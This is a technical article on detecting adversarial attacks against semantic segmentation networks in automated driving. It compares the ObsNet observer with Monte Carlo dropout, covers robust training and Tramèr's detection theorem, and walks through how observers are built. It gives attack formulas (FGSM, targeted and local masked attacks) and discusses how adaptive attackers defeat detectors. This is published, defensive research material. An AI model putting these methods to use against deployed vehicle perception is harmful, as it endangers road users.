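# Detecting adversarial attacks on driving perception: an observer network trained on attacked images, compared with Monte Carlo dropout

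## How a driving network reads an image and how an attack misleads it

Semantic segmentation gives every pixel of an image a label from a fixed list of classes, such as road, pavement, car or pedestrian. Developers of automated vehicles use neural networks for this because a labelled camera image shows where the vehicle can drive and what stands in the way. Many studies have shown that an attacker can make these networks label a scene wrongly by changing the pixel values in a pattern computed to mislead them, and that the changes can be too slight for a person to notice.

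One response is to leave the segmentation network as it is and monitor it. *Triggering Failures* (Besnier, Bursuc and colleagues, 2021) introduces a second network, ObsNet, that marks the pixels where the first network's labels are probably wrong. Can such a network show where someone has tampered with an image, and does it do so better than Monte Carlo (MC) dropout? MC dropout is an older method that runs the first network many times with random units switched off and estimates uncertainty from the set of outputs. Below, the segmentation network being monitored is called the target network, and the second network is called the observer.

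### Labels and probabilities

For each pixel position $i$ of an image $x$, a segmentation network computes a probability $P(s \mid i, x)$ for every class $s$ on its list. The label is simply the class with the largest probability:

$$m_i(x) = \arg\max_s P(s \mid i, x)$$

*The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks to Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (Bär, Löhdefink and colleagues, 2021) uses this notation. Its network, ICNet, labelled images of 1024 by 2048 pixels at about 19 frames a second on one graphics card. The vehicle's perception and planning systems then use the finished map to find drivable areas and obstacles, as *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) describes.

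The maps contain errors even without an attack. The usual measure of their accuracy is mean intersection over union. For each class, the number of pixels that both the network and the human annotators assigned to it is divided by the number that at least one of them did, and the results are averaged over the classes. ICNet reached 67% on Cityscapes, a standard collection of labelled German street scenes. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation* (Maag, Resner and Fischer, 2024) tested five newer networks on the same collection, and the best reached 82%.

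It is tempting to look for the errors in the probabilities themselves, and to distrust a pixel whose winning class got only 0.4. The trouble lies with the pixels that got 0.99. The probabilities come from a last step named softmax. The network first computes one raw score per class, a logit $z_k$, and softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

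If a pixel has logits of 4 for road, 1 for pavement and 0 for car, softmax gives probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Logits of −6, −9 and −10 give the same probabilities, because adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change the result. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues, 2026) examines this property at length. A probability of 0.936 for road therefore means only that road scored well ahead of the other classes on the list. If a sheep stands on the road and the list has no class for sheep, softmax still assigns a total probability of 1 to the listed classes, all of which are wrong for the sheep's pixels.

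Confidence is calibrated if it matches accuracy on average, so that about 80 of 100 predictions made at 0.8 are correct. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that an old 5-layer network was close to calibrated on a collection of small photographs. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was substantially higher than its accuracy. Their explanation is that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower its training loss further only by raising the probabilities it assigns to its chosen classes, and a large network has the capacity to do so.

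Guo and colleagues corrected much of this miscalibration with temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a single number fitted on held-out images. The method assumes that later images come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, an assumption that attacks break. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites earlier work in which accuracy and calibration both deteriorated as images moved away from the training distribution. Its own results are somewhat more encouraging, since the models that were best calibrated on familiar images were also best calibrated on shifted ones. Miscalibration remains a problem in segmentation, where Kirscher and colleagues describe over- and underconfidence, especially near object boundaries, on ambiguous structures and under distribution shift.

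*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows theoretically that networks built from ReLUs, a very common type of unit, give high-confidence predictions almost everywhere far from the training data. An attacked image typically lies very close to an ordinary one, so this result is more relevant to strange inputs than to attacks, for which the evidence is experimental.

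### The fast gradient sign method

An adversarial attack is a small change to an input, computed to make a network give a wrong output. The best-known recipe is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced for networks that give one label to a whole image. In the notation of segmentation it reads

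$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's output, $y$ the correct labels, and $L$ the loss, which measures the network's error. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower $L$, whereas FGSM keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise $L$. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ contains one number for every value in the image. FGSM raises the value by $\varepsilon$ where that number is positive and lowers it by the same amount where the number is negative.

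With three pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1 and a step of 0.02, the whole computation is this:

| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Sign of the gradient | + | − | + |
| Change | +0.02 | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| Attacked image | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.72 |

A step of 0.02 is about 5 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Every value moves by the same amount, regardless of the size of its gradient. If three values had gradients of 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2, the loss would rise by only about 0.02 × (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.012. But a colour image of 1024 by 2048 pixels has about 6.3 million values, and the attacker can shift every one of them in the direction that raises the loss.

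Goodfellow and colleagues used this adding-up to explain adversarial examples, arguing that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like weighted sums. In a toy case, a unit sums 6.3 million inputs with weights of +0.001 or −0.001. Changing each input by 0.02, with signs that match the weights, shifts the sum by about 126. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and typically shift it by about 0.05. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports measurements that count against this explanation. An image and its FGSM version do not lie in the same linear piece of the network's function, and the function bends more along the FGSM direction than along random ones. These results make it less clear why FGSM works so well.

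An attacker usually clips the result to the valid range, so that a value of 0.99 goes to 1.00 and not to 1.01. On the road nobody supplies the correct labels $y$, but the attacker can use the network's output on the clean image instead, as Bär and colleagues note. A larger step misleads the network more often but is easier for a person to see, as the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) explains. The gain from a larger step can be modest, though. A survey, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), quotes error rates of 63 to 69% on FGSM versions of ImageNet photographs for steps from 2 to 32.

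An attacked network often assigns high probabilities to its wrong answers. In one of Goodfellow and colleagues' tests, on handwritten digits with a large step of 0.25, a network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Segmentation networks do not always assign such high probabilities to their errors. In an FGSM example from Maag and colleagues, the probabilities spread over several classes in the attacked areas, which is a warning sign in the output. When they repeated the step several times, the network often labelled large connected areas wrongly with little uncertainty.

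An attack is generally far stronger when the attacker takes many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each and keeping the total change to every value within a limit. Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, ran 300 such steps against an ordinarily trained network on Cityscapes. The share of correctly labelled pixels fell from 95.3% to 0.0%, although no value changed by more than 1/255, or one brightness level. One FGSM step does much less damage. Sharawy, Nakshbandi and Grigorescu (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception*, report a fall from 1.00 to 0.78 at a step of 0.02. However, a score of exactly 1.00 on clean images suggests that they measured agreement with the network's own clean output, so the figure is only a rough guide.

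An attacker can also aim for a particular wrong answer by changing the image in steps that lower the loss for the labels they want. Bär and colleagues used such a method to remove the pedestrians from the label map of one street scene and the cars from another. The method relabels the unwanted pixels with the nearest class and leaves the rest of the map unchanged. The resulting map still looks plausible, which is arguably worse for a planner than an obviously disordered map.

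In segmentation, the loss is an average over all pixels, and each label depends on a wide neighbourhood of the image, so a change in one place can alter labels in another. Besnier and colleagues observe that perturbing a single pixel can affect a large area. The attacked region (the pixels the attacker changed) may therefore overlap only partly with the mislabelled region (the pixels the target network gets wrong), and a detector that finds one has not necessarily found the other.

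### What the attacker can reach

The attacks described so far are digital, meaning that the attacker alters pixel values after the camera has recorded them. This requires access to the data, which Bär and colleagues suggest an attacker could gain through cooperative perception, where vehicles and servers exchange sensor data by radio. The attacker also has little time, since a camera delivers about 20 frames a second and FGSM needs a new gradient for each. A universal perturbation avoids this problem because the attacker computes one pattern in advance and adds it to every frame. Bär and colleagues tried such a pattern on several Cityscapes images, and pedestrians and cars disappeared from the label maps in all the examples they show.

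In a physical attack, the attacker changes the scene rather than the image data, for instance by putting a printed patch on a wall or a vehicle where the camera will photograph it. The patch can be garish because the limit is on its area, not on how much each pixel changes, but it has to keep working as the distance, angle and light change. Maag and colleagues describe patch attacks as disturbing only a rectangle of the image while changing the whole prediction. Besnier and colleagues also use the term "square patch" when they test attack detection, but theirs is a digital attack that applies FGSM to a square of pixels in each test image.

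Attackers also differ in what they know. FGSM needs the gradient, and computing it directly requires the network's weights. This full access is called the white-box setting. An attacker without the weights can compute the attack on a different network and hope it also works on the target. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on digits. Attacked images computed on a second, differently trained network gave the first network an error rate of 40.9%, compared with 89.4% for images computed directly on a network of the same kind as the first. Hiding the weights therefore helps only partly, and *SegTrans* (2025) focuses on attacks that transfer between segmentation models. An attacker may also have the target network's weights without knowing that an observer is running beside it.

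### What a monitor may have to find

"Something is wrong with this part of the image" can mean at least four things on the road.

- The target network makes an ordinary mistake about a class it was trained on. Edges and small, distant objects are typical places for it.
- The scene contains an out-of-distribution (OOD) object, one for which the network had no training label. Besnier and colleagues simulate this by pasting animals into street images, and by withholding all pictures of motorcycles and trains from training. Whatever label the network gives such an object is wrong.
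- A natural disturbance such as glare or fog has degraded the image. Nobody intended it, and the labels may survive it.
- Somebody has attacked the image. Glare falls where it falls, but an attacker picks the place where an error does most harm, and can change his method once he learns of the monitor.

These categories overlap. Besnier and colleagues define OOD pixels as those from a region without training labels, and count "noise or image alterations" among them, which would include glare and attacks. More importantly, a score for "this label is probably wrong" does not identify the cause. It may stay low on attacked pixels that kept their correct labels. That is correct if the goal is to find errors, but it means the score will miss part of the tampering.

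Besnier and colleagues designed ObsNet to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) objects and trained it to predict the target network's errors. In a short section of the paper's supplement, they state that adversarial robustness is not their focus, but they observe that ObsNet can detect an attack as a by-product. They add that this is to some extent expected, because they used attacks to train it.

The observer takes in the camera image and the target network's internal activations, and produces an error map, an image of scores for how likely each label is to be wrong. Besnier and colleagues attacked small regions of the observer's training images with FGSM, because a good target network makes too few mistakes of its own for the observer to learn from. This training does not change the target network or its labels.

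MC dropout passes the same image through the target network repeatedly, with a different random selection of units switched off each time. It treats a pixel as uncertain when the combined output does not clearly favor one class. The method needs no second network and no attacked images, and it is a natural alternative to the observer because it can flag kinds of problems it was not prepared for. However, it relies only on the target network's own outputs, which the attacker set out to change.

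## Choosing between detecting an attack and withstanding it

Neither the observer nor MC dropout makes the target network less vulnerable to attacks. An engineer could instead train the target network until attacks no longer mislead it, and would then not need to monitor for them. Besnier and colleagues preferred a monitor, partly because robust training takes a lot of computation. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that detecting an attack is closer in difficulty to withstanding it than many researchers had assumed.

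### The two goals

Tramèr defines both goals for networks that give one label to a whole image. Take an image $x$ with correct label $y$, and a measure $d$ of the distance between two images, such as the largest change to any pixel value. A network $f$ is robust on $x$ at distance $\varepsilon$ if it gives the label $y$ to every image within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, including $x$ itself. Its robust risk is the expected share of images for which this fails:

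$$R^{\varepsilon}_{\text{adv}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(x,\hat{x}) \le \varepsilon} \mathbb{1}\{f(\hat{x}) \neq y\}\Big]$$

The term in the brackets is 1 as soon as a single misleading $\hat{x}$ exists within the distance, and 0 otherwise.

For detection, the network has one more possible output, $\bot$, which stands for an alarm. The robust risk with detection is

$$R^{\varepsilon}_{\text{adv-det}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(x,\hat{x}) \le \varepsilon} \mathbb{1}\{f(x) \neq y \ \text{ or } \ f(\hat{x}) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}\Big]$$

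An alarm counts as a success on an attacked image and as an error on a clean one. If alarms on clean images didn't count as errors, a system could get a perfect score by sounding the alarm on every image.

A segmentation network labels each pixel separately, but the attacker must use one altered image $\hat{x}$ for all of them. The natural measure is therefore the largest share of pixels that any $\hat{x}$ within the allowed distance can make the network mislabel. An observer fits the second definition once someone sets a threshold on its error map and replaces the label of every pixel above it with an alarm.

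The table applies both definitions to 100 pixels of an attacked image. The counts are invented, and both systems are assumed to label the clean image correctly and raise no alarms on it.

| Outcome for a pixel | Robust? | Right label or alarm? | Ordinary network with a good observer | Robust network without an observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right label, no alarm | yes | yes | 5 | 70 |
| Wrong label, alarm | no | yes | 90 | 0 |
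| Wrong label, no alarm | no | no | 5 | 30 |

The first system scores 5% on robustness and 95% on detection. The second never reports tampering, but it scores 70% on both because a correct label counts as a success under either definition. With the first system, a vehicle loses nearly all of its camera's labels but can detect the loss, while the second system preserves most of the labels but provides no way to identify the 30% that are wrong.

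Which system is better depends on how much harm a missing label does compared with a wrong one. Laidlaw (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, argues that abstaining does less harm in many safety-critical applications. That seems right when a pedestrian would otherwise be labelled as road, but an alarm also does harm if an attacker only wants the car to stop. The definition above doesn't penalise alarms under attack. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) adds a penalty for alarms that depends on how far the attacked image is from the clean one, and counts the larger of the penalties for a wrong label and an alarm. A designer can then penalise alarms about barely altered images more heavily than alarms about badly altered ones. *Learning to Verify* (2026), a recent detector paper, similarly describes judging systems that may abstain by both the quality of their predictions and the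 share of inputs on which they decide.

Both formulas take a maximum over all images within the distance, including those an adaptive attacker would choose, who knows of the detector and takes it into account. A test with one fixed attack tries a single $\hat{x}$ for each clean image, so it can only underestimate the risk. Tramèr points out that many published detectors that looked strong in their original tests failed against adaptive attackers.

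### The case for a monitor

Besnier and colleagues accept that a vehicle's perception has to be robust, but they argue that training a robust network is costly and that detecting an attack could be enough if the vehicle can fall back on other sensors, such as LiDAR and radar. In the main paper, they add that training on attacked images would still leave many blind spots and would rule out using an excellent pre-trained network unchanged.

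The paper describes robustness as requiring a trade-off between accuracy and run time. The mention of run time is puzzling, because training the same network on different images doesn't make it slower to run. The observer does add to the run time, since it needs about as much memory and computation as the target network.

They did measure accuracy. They trained the target network on the same kind of locally attacked images they used for the observer, then compared it with the ordinarily trained version on three collections of street scenes: CamVid (a small set of real images), StreetHazards (images from a driving simulator) and BDD Anomaly (real photographs).

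| Collection | Mean IoU, ordinary training | Mean IoU, trained on attacks | Pixel accuracy, ordinary training | Pixel accuracy, trained on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CamVid | 49.6 | 41.6 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| StreetHazards | 44.3 | 37.8 | 87.9 | 85.1 |
| BDD Anomaly | 42.9 | 41.5 | 87.0 | 85.9 |

The network lost 8.0 points of mean IoU (intersection over union) on CamVid and 6.5 on StreetHazards, about 15% of its score each time, but only 1.4 on BDD Anomaly. Attack size doesn't explain this pattern if the attacks used the settings listed for the observer. The step was then 0.02 on CamVid and 0.001 on both StreetHazards and BDD Anomaly, yet the network lost far more on StreetHazards than on BDD Anomaly. On StreetHazards, pixel accuracy fell by less than half as much as mean IoU. Since mean IoU gives rare and common classes the same weight, the damage there was probably mostly to classes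 that cover few pixels.

These figures all measure lost accuracy. The table doesn't report accuracy under attack, so it doesn't show how much robustness the network gained, if any. The training attacks were also single FGSM steps inside small regions, whereas researchers who want a robust network usually train on multi-step attacks over the whole image. The result is a good reason not to train the target network on Besnier and colleagues' training images, but it is much weaker evidence about how much accuracy networks generally lose when they are made robust. Newer work measures both the accuracy lost and the robustness gained.

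### What robust training buys in 2026

The usual way to make a network withstand attacks is adversarial training. For every batch of training images, a program computes an attack against the network in its current state, and the network then learns the correct labels for the attacked images, often alongside the clean ones. The standard attack for this is projected gradient descent (PGD), the many-step version of FGSM.

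Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, trained DeepLabv3, a common segmentation network, in several such ways. Their own variant, EroSeg, first attacks the pixels the network is least confident about and spreads the attack from there. The table gives mean IoU on Cityscapes. In the last column, an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 (eight brightness levels) in 20 steps.

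| Training of DeepLabv3 | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.09 | 1.54 |
| PGD, 3 steps | 52.64 | 19.19 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 46.69 | 21.92 |
| EroSeg, 3 steps | 53.35 | 20.99 |
| EroSeg, 7 steps | 50.94 | 25.41 |

The best of these networks scores 9 points lower on clean images and 24 points higher under attack. Training against more steps made the networks more robust but less accurate. The loss on clean images was smaller on Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, where training with seven-step EroSeg lowered the clean score from 76.23 to 71.49 and raised the attacked score from 5.50 to 26.59. The loss that Besnier and colleagues reported is therefore in the usual range, but robust training, when done properly, does improve scores under attack.

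How much it helps is harder to say, because a network's score under attack also depends on how strong the attacks are. Matyasko and colleagues ran six different attacks for 300 steps. They tested a robust PSPNet for Cityscapes, among other networks, that was trained with the 2021 method DDCAT. With pixel changes limited to one brightness level, it kept a mean IoU of 6.4 under the plain version of PGD and only 1.5 under the most damaging attack. Song and colleagues' 25.41 comes from a 20-step PGD test and would probably be lower in Matyasko and colleagues' tests.

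The next table gives Matyasko and colleagues' results for three robust networks under their own attack, again as mean IoU. The UPerNet networks come from a method called PIR-AT, and ADE20K is a dataset of varied scenes with many classes.

| Network and images | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| PSPNet with DDCAT, Cityscapes | 64.7 | 32.8 at 0.25/255; 14.1 at 0.5/255; 2.1 at 1/255 |
| UPerNet with PIR-AT, Pascal VOC | 75.2 | 64.7 at 4/255; 39.0 at 8/255; 9.7 at 12/255 |
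| UPerNet with PIR-AT, ADE20K | 31.8 | 18.9 at 4/255; 7.1 at 8/255; 0.8 at 12/255 |

The robust Cityscapes network does better than the ordinarily trained version, which scored 68.6 on clean images and 5.6 under an attack of a quarter of a brightness level. But a change of one level, which is too small to see, still destroys the robust network's label map. The PIR-AT networks withstand far larger changes, but the ones in this comparison were trained on everyday photographs and mixed scenes. The only robust network for street scenes in the comparison is the weaker Cityscapes one.

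*Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023), which introduced PIR-AT, argues that adversarial training is much harder for segmentation than for whole-image labels, probably because good attacks are harder to compute. PIR-AT therefore builds the segmentation network on an already robust classifier. The paper claimed up to 55.5% pixel accuracy on ADE20K at a limit of 4/255. Matyasko and colleagues measured 55.8% for a PIR-AT network at the same limit, so the claim has held for three years against newer attacks.

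Networks without such training still fail under attack. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) tested 76 segmentation models and found that 20-step attacks at 8/255 made almost all of them fail so completely that their scores couldn't be used to compare designs. Accuracy on ordinary images has improved over the years, but reliability under attack hasn't kept up.

A network that withstands a single FGSM step may still have no real robustness, because other attacks can do far more damage. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025), an ordinary network's mean IoU on Cityscapes fell from 62.57 to 28.19 under FGSM and to 0.21 under the strongest of the other attacks.

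The kind of attack matters too. *SegPAR* (2026) tests sparse attacks, which change only a few pixels but may change them a lot. Adversarial training helped substantially against these on Cityscapes but only marginally on Pascal VOC. *SegPAR* suggests that the high resolution of Cityscapes may be part of the reason, since it gives the attacker more pixels to search through. This is roughly the reverse of the ranking in the table above, although the training methods differ, and it suggests that a network's robustness to one kind of attack may not carry over to another.

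*Evaluating and Enhancing Segmentation Model Robustness with Metamorphic Testing* (2025) trained each version of DeepLabv3 for 80,000 iterations on an A100, a data-centre graphics card that could fit only two full-size Cityscapes images per batch. That study stored its attacked images in advance. Standard adversarial training computes a fresh attack for every batch, and a seven-step attack adds seven gradient computations before each update, so training takes roughly eight times the computation. A car maker can manage that once. The lost accuracy on clean images is a more lasting objection because it affects every drive, whether or not the vehicle is attacked.

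Also, a better attack may lower any of these scores under attack. A certificate removes that uncertainty because it is a proof that no change within the limit can alter a given label. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) works on such proofs and says that the robustness of segmentation has received little attention compared with that of image classification.

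### Turning a detector into a classifier

With robust segmentation in this state, detection looks like a sensible way round the problem. Tramèr's theorem limits how far round it can go.

Suppose a detector has a risk of $\alpha$ on clean images and a robust risk with detection of $\beta$ at distance $\varepsilon$. Then, the theorem states, one can build a classifier that never sounds an alarm, has a risk of at most $\alpha$ on clean images, and has a robust risk of at most $\beta$ at distance $\varepsilon/2$. This holds for any distance measure that satisfies the usual axioms of a metric. The proof gives the recipe. For an image $\hat{x}$, which may or may not be attacked, the classifier does the following:

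1. It runs the detector on $\hat{x}$. If the detector gives a label, the classifier outputs that label.
2. If the detector sounds the alarm, the classifier searches all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one, $x'$, that does not set off the alarm, and outputs the detector's label for $x'$.
3. If there is no such image, it outputs a random label.

To see why this works, suppose the detector is robust on a clean image $x$ at a distance of 8/255, and an attacker moves $x$ by at most 4/255 to get $\hat{x}$. If the detector labels $\hat{x}$, the label is right, because $\hat{x}$ is within 8/255 of $x$. If it raises an alarm, the search will find an image that doesn't, because $x$ itself is within 4/255 of $\hat{x}$ and the detector labels it correctly. The search may find a different image $x'$ first, but $x'$ is at most 4/255 from $\hat{x}$ and therefore at most 8/255 from $x$. Within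 that distance the detector either gives the right label or raises an alarm, so the label of $x'$, which raises no alarm, is right.

Tramèr notes that the same argument is familiar from error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many.

The search in step 2 makes the classifier too slow to use. For a deep network, it is an optimisation problem that nobody knows how to solve reliably, let alone for every camera frame. The theorem therefore doesn't provide a usable robust network, but it is useful for checking claims about detectors. The slow classifier needs no training data beyond what the detector used. According to Tramèr, the evidence so far suggests that robust learning is limited by data rather than computing power. If so, a claim about a detector is suspicious when it implies a slow classifier that would far outperform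 every known robust network, because nobody knows how to turn extra computation into that much robustness.

Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors for whole images. Where a paper reported false alarms and missed attacks separately, he added both rates to the ordinary error rate to get an upper bound on the claimed risk. One detector from 2021, tested on small photographs, had an ordinary error rate of 5%, a missed attack rate of at most 19% and a false alarm rate of at most 20%. These add up to 44%, so the claimed robust accuracy with detection was at least 56%. The best robust classifier that Tramèr knew of reached 10% at half the distance. For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claims implied a classifier far better than any in existence, and none of the papers mentioned this. A few claims passed the check.

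The results backed by proof agree closely with the theorem. A certified classifier reached 39% at 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255.

### How much room the theorem leaves

A second theorem proves the converse, that a classifier robust at $\varepsilon/2$ can be turned into a slow detector robust at $\varepsilon$. The detector flags an input whenever some image within $\varepsilon/2$ of it would get a different label. The two tasks are therefore equally hard, apart from computing time and a factor of two in the distance.

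A factor of two in attack size can make a useful difference. On Pascal VOC, the robust UPerNet in Matyasko and colleagues' tests labelled 88.7% of pixels correctly at 4/255 and 72.8% at 8/255, so without a detector 27.2% of pixels are wrong at the larger size. Suppose the slow detector is also applied to each pixel. If a wrong pixel in the attacked image sets off no alarm, its label must be the same everywhere within 4/255 of that image. The pixel is therefore also wrong in the image halfway back to the clean one, which is only 4/255 from the clean image. The share of wrong pixels without an alarm is thus at most 11.3%, assuming that the tests found the worst attack. However, the detector would also raise false alarms on clean images. The network's accuracy falls from 92.7% on clean images to 88.7% at 4/255, so a change of that size can overturn the labels of at least 4% of all pixels, and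 the detector would flag all of these even when there is no attack.

Those false alarms also weaken one argument for the observer, which is that it leaves the target network's accuracy unchanged. Besnier and colleagues stress this, and it is true of the labels themselves, but a vehicle that ignores flagged pixels loses the correct labels among them. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) proves that a trade-off between ordinary performance and robustness remains whatever method one uses to decide when to abstain. A monitor mostly replaces wrong labels with missing ones, and the engineer sets the balance between the two by choosing a threshold.

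Tramèr's theorem says nothing against a detector that catches some attacks and misses others. Besnier and colleagues claim no more than that: they apply one fixed kind of attack to a region of each test image and report average scores. Such a detector can be useful against an attacker who doesn't know about it. A claim that an observer catches nearly every attack within 8/255 on street scenes would be another matter. It would imply a slow network that labels nearly every pixel correctly at 4/255, whereas the robust Cityscapes network in the tests above was down to about 4% of pixels at 1/255. (Strictly, the theorem carries over to segmentation one pixel at a time, so the claim would have to hold for the worst attack on each pixel.)

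The theorem does not cover patches. Its proof adds two distances of 4/255 to get one of at most 8/255, but two small patches in different corners of an image do not add up to one larger patch. The theorem also does not cover the square regions in the ObsNet test if the attacker can put the square anywhere. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022) offers both certified recovery and certified detection for patches. For recovery, the method takes a majority vote over several predictions and certifies the pixels on which all votes agree. No patch of the assumed size can change the labels of these pixels. For detection, it computes a map of verified pixels, and if a patch changes a prediction, the affected pixels are no longer verified. *CrossCert* (2024) makes the same distinction between certified recovery and certified detection for classifiers.

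The choice can also depend on what is assumed about the attacker. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) describes a setting in which classifiers that may abstain are provably robust. There too, a stricter threshold makes the method abstain more often, eventually on natural images as well.

An engineer can build a system that both detects attacks and withstands them. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (2022) describes how to train a single network to do both, using a loss with three parts. The first penalises errors on clean images, and the second penalises wrong labels under the worst attack. The third also covers the worst attack but accepts an alarm in place of the right label. Two weights set the balance between the parts. This method lacks the observer's main convenience, which is that it works with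 a target network somebody else has already trained. An engineer could also put an observer beside a robustly trained network, but the observer would then have fewer errors to detect and fewer examples of errors to learn from.

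## Building and training an observer on attacked images

Besnier and colleagues trained their observer on street images with small attacked regions, but otherwise the recipe is ordinary supervised training. The observer produces one number per pixel, and training moves that number towards 1 where the target network's label is wrong and towards 0 where it is right. In the paper's notation,

$$\text{Obs}(x, \text{Seg}_r(x)) \approx \Pr[\text{Seg}(x) \neq y]$$

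Here $x$ is the image, $\text{Seg}(x)$ is the label the target network gives a pixel, $y$ is the correct label, and $\text{Seg}_r(x)$ is activations from inside the target network.

Building the observer requires a trained target network, access to its weights, and hand-labelled street images. The target network's own training images are enough, so the builder doesn't have to collect pictures of strange objects or real attacks. A network that runs on someone else's server and returns only labels is unsuitable, because the builder can't compute its gradients or read its activations.

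### Freezing and copying the target network

The first step is to freeze the target network's weights so that training the observer doesn't change them. This leaves the label map unchanged and keeps the observer's task stable. If the target network kept learning, its errors would change, and the observer would have to keep relearning where they are.

The program can still compute an attack when the target network's weights are frozen, because gradients pass back through every layer without changing the weights.

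Freezing the target network's weights may not stop it from changing. Many segmentation networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations using running averages of their mean and variance. In common software libraries, these averages still update in training mode, so attacked images would gradually alter the network. The builder has to switch the network to evaluation mode, which also turns off any dropout units that would otherwise make some of its errors random.

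The observer starts as a copy of the target network. Besnier and colleagues used a Bayesian SegNet as the target network in most of their experiments, so ObsNet was a SegNet too. A SegNet has an encoder, which shrinks the image step by step while extracting features, and a decoder, which enlarges the result back to full size. *Instance-Aware Observer Network for Out-of-Distribution Object Segmentation* (Besnier, Bursuc and colleagues, 2022) paired the newer DeepLabv3+ with an observer of the same design on two of its three datasets.

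The observer starts with a copy of the target network's layers and weights, and training then adjusts the copy. The last layer has to be different because the target network computes scores for 12 classes at each pixel on CamVid, while the observer needs only a single score. The earlier layers can start from filters that already respond to roads, cars and buildings.

Next, the builder connects the two networks with skip connections, which carry several of the target network's feature maps into the observer. A feature map is a layer's activations, arranged as a grid with a list of numbers at every position. The observer also receives the camera image. Both networks have the same layers, so each map is the right size for the observer's matching layer.

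The builder can either add the target network's map to the observer's own map or stack the two. In *Learning Uncertainty for Safety-Oriented Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, Besnier, Picard and Briot (2021) train an observer on artificial glare and call the links residual connections, a term that normally implies addition. Stacking doubles the number of inputs to the next layer, so the copied weights cover only half of them, and the weights for the other half need new starting values.

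Besnier and colleagues tested these choices on CamVid OOD, a version of CamVid with an animal pasted into each of the 233 test images. The observers in this comparison trained on ordinary, unattacked images. FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%, so lower is better. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random positive above a random negative, so 50% is chance.

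| Observer, trained without attacks | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Full design | 54.2 | 89.1 |
| Without the copied starting weights | 55.7 | 88.7 |
| Without the camera image | 57.0 | 88.2 |
| Small network | 60.3 | 85.3 |
| Without skip connections | 81.3 | 74.4 |

The test images contained no attacks, so the figures measure how well each observer finds OOD objects and the target network's ordinary mistakes, but not how well it detects attacks.

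Leaving out the skip connections is by far the worst choice. Without them, the observer has to predict where the target network will fail from the image alone, with no information about how that network processed it. It can still learn that edges and distant objects are risky in general. But its FPR95 is 81.3, worse than the 65.4 achieved without an observer by distrusting pixels with a low softmax probability.

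Leaving out the image lowers performance much less, probably because the activations already contain most of the information the observer needs. The small network has three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, which Besnier and colleagues adapted from ConfidNet, an earlier network for predicting errors. It would need less computing power, so a builder with little available might accept the 6-point loss. The copied weights improve the result by only 1.5 points.

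### Attacking a random shape

With the two networks connected, training can begin. For each training image, the program draws a random shape at a random position and applies FGSM inside it. Besnier and colleagues call this a local adversarial attack (LAA):

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\text{Seg}(x), y)\big)\,\Omega(x)$$

This is the FGSM formula with one more factor, the mask $\Omega(x)$. The mask is 1 for pixels inside the shape and 0 outside, so pixels outside the shape keep their original values.

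The mask limits where the image changes, but the loss $L$ still covers the whole image. The program moves each value inside the shape in the direction that raises this total loss, so some of the resulting errors can lie outside the shape. A builder who wants the errors to stay inside could also restrict the loss to the shape, although the formula doesn't do this.

The formula uses the correct label $y$, but the experiments used two variants that don't need it. One lowers the probability of the class $c$ that the target network currently predicts:

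$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x(-\log p_c)\big)\,\Omega(x)$$

The other raises the probability of a randomly chosen different class $k$:

$$\tilde{x} = x - \varepsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x(-\log p_k)\big)\,\Omega(x)$$

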